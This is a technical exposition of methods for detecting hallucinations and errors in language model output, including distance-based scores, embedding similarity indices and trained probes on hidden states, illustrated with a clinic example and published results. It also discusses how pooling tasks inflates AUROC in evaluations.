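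The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ exists only if there are more reference texts than dimensions. An encoder with 384 dimensions needs at least 385 approved answers, and many more for a stable estimate. A variant called robust density estimation first projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, then estimates the covariance in a way that reduces the influence of outliers (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*). Vectors of very different lengths also fit a Gaussian badly. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that scaling every vector to length 1 improved the detection of unfamiliar images across 44 models.

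### Subtracting a background distance

Some texts are unusual by any standard, for instance because of garbled formatting, and a large Mahalanobis distance then has little to do with the subject. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance, measured from a Gaussian fitted to broader data:

$$\text{RMD}(\mathbf{x})=\text{MD}(\mathbf{x})-\text{MD}_0(\mathbf{x}).$$

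In the example, suppose general text has the same mean but a variance of 25 along the diagonal and 1 across it.

| | Answer A at (9, 9) | Answer B at (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.56 | 8.00 |
| Background distance | 1.28 | 8.00 |
| Relative distance | 2.28 | 0.00 |

B is as far from general texts as from approved answers, so its relative distance is zero and A again ranks as the more unusual answer.

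Real vectors have hundreds of directions like the one in which B deviates. When Ren and colleagues compared two similar image collections, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated them, and the rest mostly added noise. The correction also helped with text. On CLINC, a set of user requests grouped by intent, it raised the AUROC for detecting requests with an unknown intent from 0.755 to 0.920, using features from BERT, a pretrained text encoder. After BERT was fine-tuned on the task, both distances reached about 0.98.

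### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

These AUROCs measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) had the same goal in an early paper on text generation, *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*. They tested plain Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation on translation, summarisation and question answering. They averaged the hidden states of an input or output into one vector and measured its distance from the training data. They compared these methods mainly with ensembles, which combine several versions of a model and are much slower to run.

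The distances outperformed ensembles in most settings. With a translation model trained on English-to-German data, most ensembles did worse than chance at recognising French input, while both distances gave usable scores. In question answering, ensembles also failed to detect a switch from English to Russian questions. With an English-to-Russian translation model, however, ensembles did slightly better than the distances on French sentences and Reddit comments, and robust density estimation failed in some summarisation tests.

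Vazhentsev and colleagues found lower output quality on the unfamiliar data in every pairing they tried. But some of those inputs were in another language or had their words shuffled, which leaves a model little chance of answering well. In such tests, a score that detects unfamiliar inputs will also appear to detect errors.

Whether a text scores as unfamiliar also depends on the model that produces the vectors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa, another pretrained encoder, before and after fine-tuning it on a classification task. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC for detecting new classes, such as an unknown topic, from 0.74 to 0.89. For texts with the same classes but a different background, such as long film reviews instead of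 short ones, it lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.72.

The likely cause is that fine-tuning discards features the task doesn't need. The short reviews averaged 19 tokens and the long ones 230, so length alone could distinguish them. As fine-tuning went on, a sentence's length and word order became harder to recover from the vectors, and detection of the long reviews declined at the same time. Training methods meant to preserve the original features restored only part of the lost detection performance, so the study's solution was to combine distances computed with the original encoder and the fine-tuned one. An encoder fine-tuned to sort a clinic's questions by department might therefore detect a new specialty but miss a switch from one-line answers to full letters.

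### Why an unfamiliar input need not get a wrong answer

Predicting an error from a large distance takes two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first is that an input with an unusual vector is unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that these methods test whether an input's features lie far from the training features, not whether the input comes from another distribution. The second is that the model will get unfamiliar inputs wrong. A model can be insensitive to whatever has changed, and its output then stays just as good. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tested this second inference with an image classifier and many sets of corrupted pictures, and found that a set's distance from the training data did not reliably predict accuracy.

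For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provides the most useful evidence because it reports both distance and quality. Ren, Luo and colleagues trained an English-to-French translation model and tested it on sentences from other sources. The AUROC in the table measures how well the relative distance of the input separated each source from held-out familiar sentences. BLEURT and BLEU both compare a translation with a human one. BLEURT uses a trained model, and BLEU counts shared phrases.

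| Source of test sentences | AUROC for unfamiliarity | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, held out | – | 0.674 | 41.8 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.781 | 53.8 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 39.8 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.643 | 34.2 |
| Computing | 0.959 | 0.588 | 28.3 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 | 22.8 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 | 12.9 |

Distance and translation quality are correlated across the sources as a whole, but the 2014 news was an exception. It scored as clearly unfamiliar, yet its translations were better than the familiar ones by BLEURT and only slightly worse by BLEU. A rule that withheld unfamiliar input would have discarded them needlessly. The legal sentences came from a different collection but shared much of their vocabulary with the training data. They scored as more familiar than the held-out sentences and had the best translations of all.

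Familiarity doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In the same study, people rated summaries from a model fine-tuned on BBC articles, and Ren and colleagues compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On new BBC articles, the relative distance of the summary had a $\tau$ of 0.053, against 0.256 for perplexity. With articles and dialogues from other sources mixed in, relative distance did better than perplexity, at 0.385 against 0.300. Part of this gain must come from telling the sources apart, since the model summarised dialogues much worse than news. But distance also tracked quality within the dialogues ($\tau$ of 0.314), perhaps because bad summaries of unfamiliar text can look very strange. One failed summary in the study consists only of a copyright notice.

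At the clinic, a draft that gives ten times the right dose of a common antibiotic will lie close to the approved answers about it. Perplexity might detect something that distance misses, and distance may detect strange inputs that perplexity misses. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores gave a $\tau$ of 0.415 on the mixed data, with almost no loss on the BBC articles (0.250).

### Distances for each token, fitted to correctness

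In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tried to predict errors from these distances. Distances computed from one averaged vector per answer had given a PRR near or below zero on most of their datasets. Their method instead computes distances for each token separately, and uses correctness labels both to choose the reference data and to weight the distances.

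1. Collect the model's answers to a set of training questions, grade them, and split them into two parts.
2. From the first part, keep only the tokens of good answers. A good answer is an exact match on some datasets and an AlignScore above 0.3 on others.
3. For each layer of the model, compute the mean and covariance of those tokens' hidden states. The relative version also fits a background from answers to other prompts.
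4. For each answer in the second part, compute every token's distance at every layer and average over tokens. This gives one number per layer.
5. Compress these numbers to ten with PCA, because neighbouring layers give similar values.
6. Fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of the quality grade from the ten numbers.
7. Recompute the means and covariances with all the training answers.

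Step 2 filters the reference texts so that the distance is measured from answers the model got right, rather than from everything it has seen. This filter alone raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. The resulting score is a hybrid of a reference score and a probe, since it uses hidden states and learns from labels.

Two other versions also use sequence probability (MSP). One adds MSP as an input to the regression. The other ranks answers by MSP alone when the distance score is low, and by a weighted mix of the MSP and distance ranks when it is high. The table gives in-domain PRR with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. SAPLMA is an earlier probe on the model's middle layer.

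| Dataset | MSP | SAPLMA | Relative distances | Distances with MSP in the regression | Rank-based mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
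| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8k (mathematics problems) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

The distances help a lot on medical questions and mathematics. On trivia they are far worse than MSP when used alone, and on CNN/DailyMail they are useless. The method adds 5 to 8% to the time the model needs for an answer, whereas the sampling methods in the same comparison added 315 to 700%. Training on 200 to 500 labelled answers nearly matched training on the full set on most of the datasets, but not on MedQUAD.

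Vazhentsev and colleagues also claim strong generalisation to new data. To test this, they trained on 400 examples from each dataset except one and evaluated on the one left out. They report seven results from five left-out datasets, and averaging these gives the following PRRs.

| Method | In-domain | Left out | Left out, without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (untrained) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| SAPLMA | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
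| Distances with MSP in the regression | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Rank-based mix | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The evidence for the claim is the rank-based mix, which beats MSP on average even on data it wasn't trained for. Nearly all of that lead comes from MMLU, where the mix scored 0.770, more than the 0.609 it reached with in-domain training. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, its results are within 0.01 of MSP's, which suggests that it relies mostly on sequence probability there. That is a sensible fallback, but it isn't evidence that the distances transfer. The test was also fairly mild, since the training mixture often included other datasets from the same task. Vazhentsev and colleagues themselves advise caution outside the training domain, and Stacey and colleagues found much larger losses in independent tests.

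### Similarity to a source document

A clinic without access to hidden states can still compare embeddings. If the system retrieves documents for the model to use, the obvious check is whether the answer resembles any of them. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, defines the score for an answer $r$ and retrieved documents $D$ as

$$S(r)=1-\max_{d\in D}\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{d}),$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are the embeddings. An answer that closely matches one document scores near 0, even if it has nothing in common with the others.

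One false sentence in a long answer barely changes the embedding of the whole answer. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) therefore splits the answer and the source into sentences, finds the most similar source sentence for each answer sentence, and averages those similarities. The answer sentence with the weakest match is the most likely to lack support, so a reviewer can check it first.

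Similarity to the document can be misleading when the question resembles it too. An answer that merely rephrases the question will then seem well supported. The Semantic Grounding Index, from Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, compares the two similarities. With $\theta$ for the angle between two embeddings, $q$ for the question and $c$ for the source document,

$$\text{SGI}=\frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)},\qquad \theta(a,b)=\arccos\big(\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})\big).$$

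A value above 1 means the answer is closer to the document than to the question, and a value below 1 is a warning. Three invented answers to a question about a drug leaflet show how the two scores differ.

| Answer | Angle to question | Angle to leaflet | SGI | One minus cosine to leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the leaflet | 60° | 40° | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| Rephrases the question | 30° | 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
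| Is about something else | 85° | 80° | 1.06 | 0.83 |

The index passes the irrelevant answer because that answer is far from both the question and the leaflet, so Marín limits the index to answers that stay too close to the question. The plain document score easily flags the irrelevant answer. Neither score measures whether an answer agrees with the leaflet, and Sinha found that document similarity failed badly on realistic errors.

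### Direction from question to answer

Often there is no source document. Marín's Directional Grounding Index uses a file of verified question-and-answer pairs instead, and asks whether a new answer departs from its question in the usual direction. For each pair, subtract the question's embedding from the answer's and scale the result to length 1:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}(q,r)=\frac{\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{q}}{\|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{q}\|}.$$

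Here $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ already have length 1. Averaging these directions over the $N$ verified pairs and rescaling gives a reference direction $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$, and the score of a new pair is its cosine with that direction:

$$\Gamma(q,r)=\boldsymbol{\delta}(q,r)^{\top}\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}.$$

If two verified pairs have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.7, 0.7) and $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is about (0.71, 0.71). A new pair with direction (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.99, while one with direction (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.14 and looks suspect.

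This works only if verified answers share a direction. If the two pairs had pointed in opposite directions, their average would have been zero, leaving no $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ to compare with. In a mixed file the average may be short, and a few unusual pairs can then determine its direction, so its length is worth checking before rescaling. Marín also defines a local version, which computes the direction from only the 15 verified questions closest to the new one. This suits a clinic whose file covers both dosing and appointment rules, but for a question from a new specialty it will still use the 15 closest questions, even if they are all distant.

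Marín expects the index to detect answers that contain foreign content, such as an invented mechanism, and to miss answers that contain a wrong fact but are otherwise normal. On a set of common misconceptions, the index scored close to chance, as expected.

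## Training a classifier to predict errors

Spread and reference scores use a formula chosen in advance. A trained classifier instead learns from graded answers which properties of a text or vector correlate with mistakes. The clinic would build one in five steps.

1. Collect answers from the model it will use, to the kinds of question its staff ask.
2. Grade each answer as right or wrong to get correctness labels.
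3. Choose the classifier's input: the text itself, hidden states, or a few numbers computed from embeddings.
4. Train the classifier on most of the graded answers.
5. Keep the rest out of training, some for choosing settings and a threshold and some for a final test.

The first two steps take most of the work. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write texts such as biographies of fairly famous people, and the models got them partly wrong. The researchers did not use errors written on purpose, because these can differ from the errors a model makes by itself. GPT-4o split each text into individual claims and marked each one as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. Grading the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. GPT-4o also graded the test answers, so the test can't reveal GPT-4o's systematic mistakes.

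For step 4, the usual training loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $p_i$ is the classifier's probability of error. A wrong answer adds 0.11 to the sum if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The simplest classifier, logistic regression, computes $p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input vector, training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

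In step 5, all answers to the same question belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the classifier has memorized questions.

### A fine-tuned encoder that takes text as input

A text classifier needs no access to the answering model, so the clinic could use one with a commercial system. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained encoder, as such a classifier. They joined the question, the source document and the response into one text, added a classification layer to the encoder, and trained the whole network for three passes over the data.

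Their data came from HaluEval, a benchmark of question answering, dialogue and summarisation in which ChatGPT wrote the false responses on request. They used 30,000 examples, half of them false, and trained on 21,000. On the test set, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.977 overall, with 0.996 for question answering, 0.988 for summaries and 0.944 for dialogue. A version of DeBERTa trained only on general NLI data reached 0.650. The cosine similarity between source and response, a measure similar to the document score in the previous section, had an AUROC of about 0.38, which would rise to only 0.62 with its sign reversed.

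Chundru and Biswas also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of 20 runs. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.2%, but AUROC hardly changed (0.978), so the extra computation mainly helped with answers near the threshold.

A usable detector probably needs more than the 5,000 labelled examples that Chundru and Biswas conclude are enough. F1 jumps from 0.01 to 0.70 at that point, but flagging every example would give 0.667. With half the training data, F1 was 0.82, so a clinic starting without labelled data should probably plan for 10,000 examples or more. The reported F1 for summaries (0.96) is also too high for the reported accuracy (0.94), which allows an F1 of at most 0.943 on balanced data.

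Natural errors seem harder to detect than the ones ChatGPT was instructed to write. RAGTruth is a set of responses that six language models wrote from source passages, in which people marked every unsupported span. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran the larger version of LettuceDetect, an encoder fine-tuned on these marks, on the RAGTruth test set. It had an AUROC of 0.864 and took 81 milliseconds per response on a data-centre GPU.

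Chundru and Biswas also removed the source document from the test inputs. F1 dropped from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. They take the overall drop as evidence of genuine entailment reasoning. The question-answering result suggests the opposite, because the classifier did almost as well with no source to compare against.

### Probes on hidden states

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, the best-known probe, which is designed to tell true statements from false ones. Its input is the hidden state of a statement's last token at one layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns this vector into a probability that the statement is true.

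Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on 6,084 short statements about six subjects. For most subjects they took a true fact from a table, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and made a false version by copying the value from another row. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT reached 54%. BERT is an old encoder, but the gap suggests that a statement's truth is much easier to recover from the hidden states of a large language model than from a general-purpose embedding.

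Statements filled in from a table are simpler than real answers. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, partly because it classified too many sentences as true. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

Semantic entropy probes avoid the need for correctness labels in training. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, built them as follows.

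1. For each training question, generate one answer and store a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Choose the cut-off that divides the entropies into the two tightest groups, high and low. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.3, it falls between 0.3 and 1.6.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

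After training, the probe needs one answer instead of ten. It can also use the hidden state of the question's last token, so a clinic could route a question to a pharmacist before the model writes anything. The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. On familiar datasets, their AUROCs for detecting errors were within about three points of those of probes trained on correctness, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

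The probe can't outdo its target, however. Like semantic entropy itself, it misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty heads use other signals from inside the model. For each token, they take the attention weights from every layer and attention head to the few preceding tokens, and the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these features for the whole text, averages its output over the tokens of each claim, and predicts the probability that the claim is false. The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 5% to the running time. Like SAPLMA, it requires access to the model's internals.

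Shelmanov and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores the share of false claims, which was 0.29 here. On biographies written by Mistral 7B, the uncertainty head reached 0.66, SAPLMA 0.54 and an adaptation of MSP to single claims 0.41. Part of the uncertainty head's advantage came from its features. On validation data, the same transformer reached 0.64 with attention and probabilities but 0.58 with hidden states, where it started to overfit after one to three passes over the data.

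Stacey and colleagues compared the two methods on whole answers, with 1,800 training examples each and AlignScore as the label. The table gives the methods' in-domain PRR, averaged over three datasets with short answers and three with long ones.

| Estimator | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Gemma 2 9B, short | Gemma 2 9B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (untrained) | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.10 |
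| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, top layer | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The uncertainty head's lead over SAPLMA mostly disappears in this comparison. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because this one averages the hidden states of all response tokens for SAPLMA and scores whole answers instead of single claims. With 1,800 labels, the best probe beats MSP on short answers by only 0.06 with Llama and 0.02 with Gemma. On long answers, MSP is useless and the probes help somewhat, but a PRR of about 0.3 would still leave the clinic with many undetected errors.

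### Choosing the layer, the token and the labels

Middle layers usually work best, probably because the last layers mainly serve to predict the next token. With Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA's accuracy was 83% at the middle layer and 71% at the last. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models. In every model with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through. The best layer can change with the data. For OPT, it was layer 20 on statements from tables and layer 28 on the model's own sentences, a shift that Azaria and Mitchell could not explain. A clinic should therefore choose the layer using its own model's answers.

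The next choice is which tokens to use. Stacey and colleagues found almost no in-domain difference between averaging the hidden states of all response tokens (PRR of 0.58) and taking only the last response token (0.57). Using the last token before the response gave 0.46, but this is still useful if the clinic wants a warning before the model answers.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the hidden state of the response's first token to predict whether answers to trivia questions were right. With Llama 3 8B, the classifier was 76% accurate, compared with 70% for always predicting "right" and 79% for asking the model how confident it was in its answer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier beat both baselines, at 78% against 57% for always predicting the more common class and 73% for asking the model.

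The labelling method matters most for long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained one SAPLMA probe on AlignScore labels and another on the verdicts of a language model acting as judge, then tested both in-domain with AlignScore. The first probe had a PRR of 0.69 on short answers and 0.39 on long ones, compared with 0.66 and −0.08 for the second. The second probe may still have learned something, because the two grading methods may disagree about which long answers are good. The clinic should have pharmacists grade a sample by hand before it trusts either method. The choice of layer, averaging and labels all have larger effects on unfamiliar data than these in-domain results suggest.

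### Using a second model to read the answers

A clinic that buys access to a closed model can still use a probe by taking hidden states from another model, which Rathmayr and colleagues call the observer. The observer processes the source passages, the question and the finished response in one pass and generates no text. They average its hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer, reduce the result to 512 dimensions with PCA, and train a logistic regression on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. The label records whether any part of the response lacks support in the passages, not whether it is false.

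Four observers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each, had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 on RAGTruth's test set. The smallest took 60 milliseconds per response and the largest took 198. Averaging the largest observer's score with LettuceDetect's gave an AUROC of 0.924, so the two methods must make partly different mistakes.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether the response contained anything unsupported. The AUROCs from those replies ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They wrote only one prompt and didn't tune it, so better prompting would probably narrow the gap. But the comparison shows that the hidden states held usable information that the replies to this prompt didn't reveal.

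Averaging over tokens mattered much more here than in Stacey and colleagues' tests. In cross-validation it gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for a single token near the end of the response. RAGTruth responses are often long, and an unsupported sentence can occur anywhere in them, which may explain the difference.

The probe also overfits easily. Logistic regression on all 5,120 dimensions of the 14-billion-parameter observer, with default settings, reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but about 0.80 on the test set. Reducing the dimensions to 512 raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Penalising large weights more heavily worked at least as well, so the probe overfitted because its weights were too loosely constrained.

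The best probe's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.894 when the responses of all six answering models were pooled, but 0.857 when it was calculated for each model separately and then averaged. The models differ widely in how often their responses contain unsupported content, from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B, so a probe tested on pooled responses gains AUROC by telling the models' styles apart. The averaged figure is the better guide for a clinic that uses one model.

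### How simple the classifier can be

Almost any classifier works if it is given the right directions in the space of hidden states. Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with right and wrong answers. They ran each answer through a model and trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token. It reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across their eleven models.

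They then reduced the hidden states with partial least squares, which, unlike PCA, finds the directions most strongly related to the labels. Two to eight dimensions were enough, and adding more usually lowered performance. For GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

In the reduced space they compared several geometric classifiers, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. All of them came within 0.02 of the logistic regression's AUROC in the nine models tested. The simplest uses only the average position of right answers, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$, and that of wrong ones, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$:

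$$\text{conf}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{e^{-\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|}}{e^{-\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|}+e^{-\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_i\|}} .$$

An answer at distance 1 from the average of the right answers and 2 from the average of the wrong answers gets a confidence of 0.73. The rule works because right and wrong answers form similarly shaped clusters with different centres, so modelling the shape of each cluster doesn't improve the confidence estimate.

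Labels, however, were essential. Geometric features computed without them had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. With GPT-2, the two-average rule's AUROC rose from 0.60 with just 5 labelled examples to 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Cho and colleagues describe 0.69 as 90% of the full value, but since guessing gives 0.5, it is about three-quarters of the achievable gain.

These results come from models processing answers that people wrote. Cho and colleagues leave open whether the same geometry holds for answers that a model generates, which are what the clinic would need to score.

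### Logistic regression on a few geometric features

The third kind of input needs no hidden states and very few weights. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, put the same question to five copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, for example to reason analytically or to argue against the obvious answer. The majority answer is the one to be scored. A sentence encoder, BGE-large, embeds the five written explanations, and Jiang computes seven numbers from the embeddings:

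- the average distance between all explanations;
- the same average within the majority, and within the minority;
- the distance between the centres of the two groups;
- the average distance of minority explanations from the majority's centre;
- the distance of the majority's centre from the centre of all five;
- the share of the variation that lies along a single direction.

A logistic regression combines these with the majority's share of the vote. Jiang trained and tested it by cross-validation on 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, labeling each question by whether the majority answer was right. The embeddings require no further calls to the language model, but the clinic would pay for five answers to every question.

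| Method | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's share of the vote | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| Distance of the majority's centre from the overall centre | 0.772 | 0.160 |
| Logistic regression on eight features | 0.773 | 0.040 |

Training barely improved the ranking but cut the calibration error to a quarter of the fixed distance's. Fitting any score to labelled answers would probably give much of that improvement in calibration. A logistic regression on the fixed distance alone would have been a fairer comparison, but Jiang doesn't report one. Jiang's best method (0.802) replaced the geometry with the language model's ratings of the disagreement, such as how strong the minority's arguments were. For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the embeddings therefore added almost nothing to counting votes.

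### What training adds, and the risk it brings

A classifier can learn which deviations go with errors, whereas a fixed distance scores every deviation by a preset rule. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, answer A was at (9, 9) and answer B at (7, 3), and Mahalanobis distance ranked B as more unusual. Suppose that wrong answers in the clinic's graded set tend to lie further up the rising diagonal. Logistic regression would then give both coordinates the same positive weight. It would flag A, whose coordinates add up to 18, and pass B, whose coordinates add up to 10, the same sum as for the average approved answer.

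This also lets a classifier catch errors that a model makes consistently. On TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions, Cho and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.80 to 0.94 for probes on the same four models. On ordinary questions, the probes' advantage over asking the model about its own answer mostly disappeared.

The same flexibility creates the risk. Suppose most of the wrong answers in the clinic's file concern children's doses, and the rising diagonal separates children's doses from adults'. A classifier that detects questions about children then has just as low a training loss as one that detects errors. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so a file of a few thousand answers will contain many such coincidences.

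Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels to test whether SAPLMA was just memorising its training data. Training accuracy fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, which shows that the probe was using real regularities in the data. But the test doesn't show whether those regularities are a signal of truth or coincidences like the one about children's doses.

Kossen and colleagues found that probes on Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers. They suspect that the probes were mostly recognising yes-or-no questions. Among their datasets, only BioASQ has many such questions, and their semantic entropy tends to be low because the answers can vary less in meaning.

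SAPLMA's training set also lacked negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes later tests in which the classifier failed on them. A classifier trained only on a clinic's approved answers about what to prescribe could similarly fail on a draft about what to avoid.

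## Checking that an in-domain result is not a shortcut

A high in-domain AUROC shows that an estimator's scores tend to be higher for wrong answers in one dataset, but it doesn't show why. If the errors in the clinic's file are mostly in answers about children's doses, a classifier that had only learned to recognise questions on that topic would do just as well on held-out answers from the file, because the same coincidence holds there. The clinic has to look for such coincidences directly.

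### A rule based only on the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortcut in the RAGTruth dataset, which mixes three tasks: answering everyday questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). The paper's rule labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer sound, and has an AUROC of 0.712 on answers from Llama 2 7B.

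Published results for trained detectors on the same data are hardly better, at 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.714 for semantic entropy probes. ReDeEP (Sun et al., 2025) reaches 0.733 when it scores single tokens and 0.746 when it scores longer chunks. It combines two signals from inside the model, treating hallucination as more likely when the model pays little attention to the source text and when the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, change the output strongly. With Llama 2 13B, the task rule reaches 0.809 and token-level ReDeEP 0.818.

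The rule works because the tasks have very different error rates. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The gap is wider in the test set, which has 150 answers per task and rates of 82%, 35% and 34%. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and only 27 of the 224 sound ones (12%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of sound answers passed, which here is (0.544 + 0.879)/2 = 0.712.

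### How pooling inflates AUROC

Suppose the clinic's model writes 100 discharge letters, 80 of which contain an error, and answers 100 short dosing questions, 20 of them incorrectly. An estimator gives every letter a random score between 0.6 and 0.9 and every dosing answer a random score between 0.1 and 0.4. Within each task, these scores are useless for detecting errors, with an expected AUROC of 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, which form 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

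| Wrong answer | Right answer | Pairs | Ranked correctly (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Dosing answer | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Letter | Letter | 1,600 | 800 |
| Dosing answer | Dosing answer | 1,600 | 800 |
| Dosing answer | Letter | 400 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 8,000/10,000 = 0.80. PRR can be misleading in the same way, since the same scores give a PRR of 0.60 over the full range of rejection rates. The clinic can see from the scores that letters go wrong more often, but it could have learned that by counting errors, and the scores don't help a pharmacist decide which letter to check first.

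In general, let $w_s$ be the share of all wrong answers that come from task $s$, $r_t$ the share of all right answers that come from task $t$, and $A_{st}$ the chance that a wrong answer from $s$ scores as more uncertain than a right one from $t$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_{s}\sum_{t}w_s\,r_t\,A_{st},$$

and only the terms with $s=t$ measure discrimination within a task. In the RAGTruth test set for Llama 2 7B, those terms cover just 27% of the pairs. Another 48% compare a wrong data-to-text answer with a right answer from one of the other two tasks.

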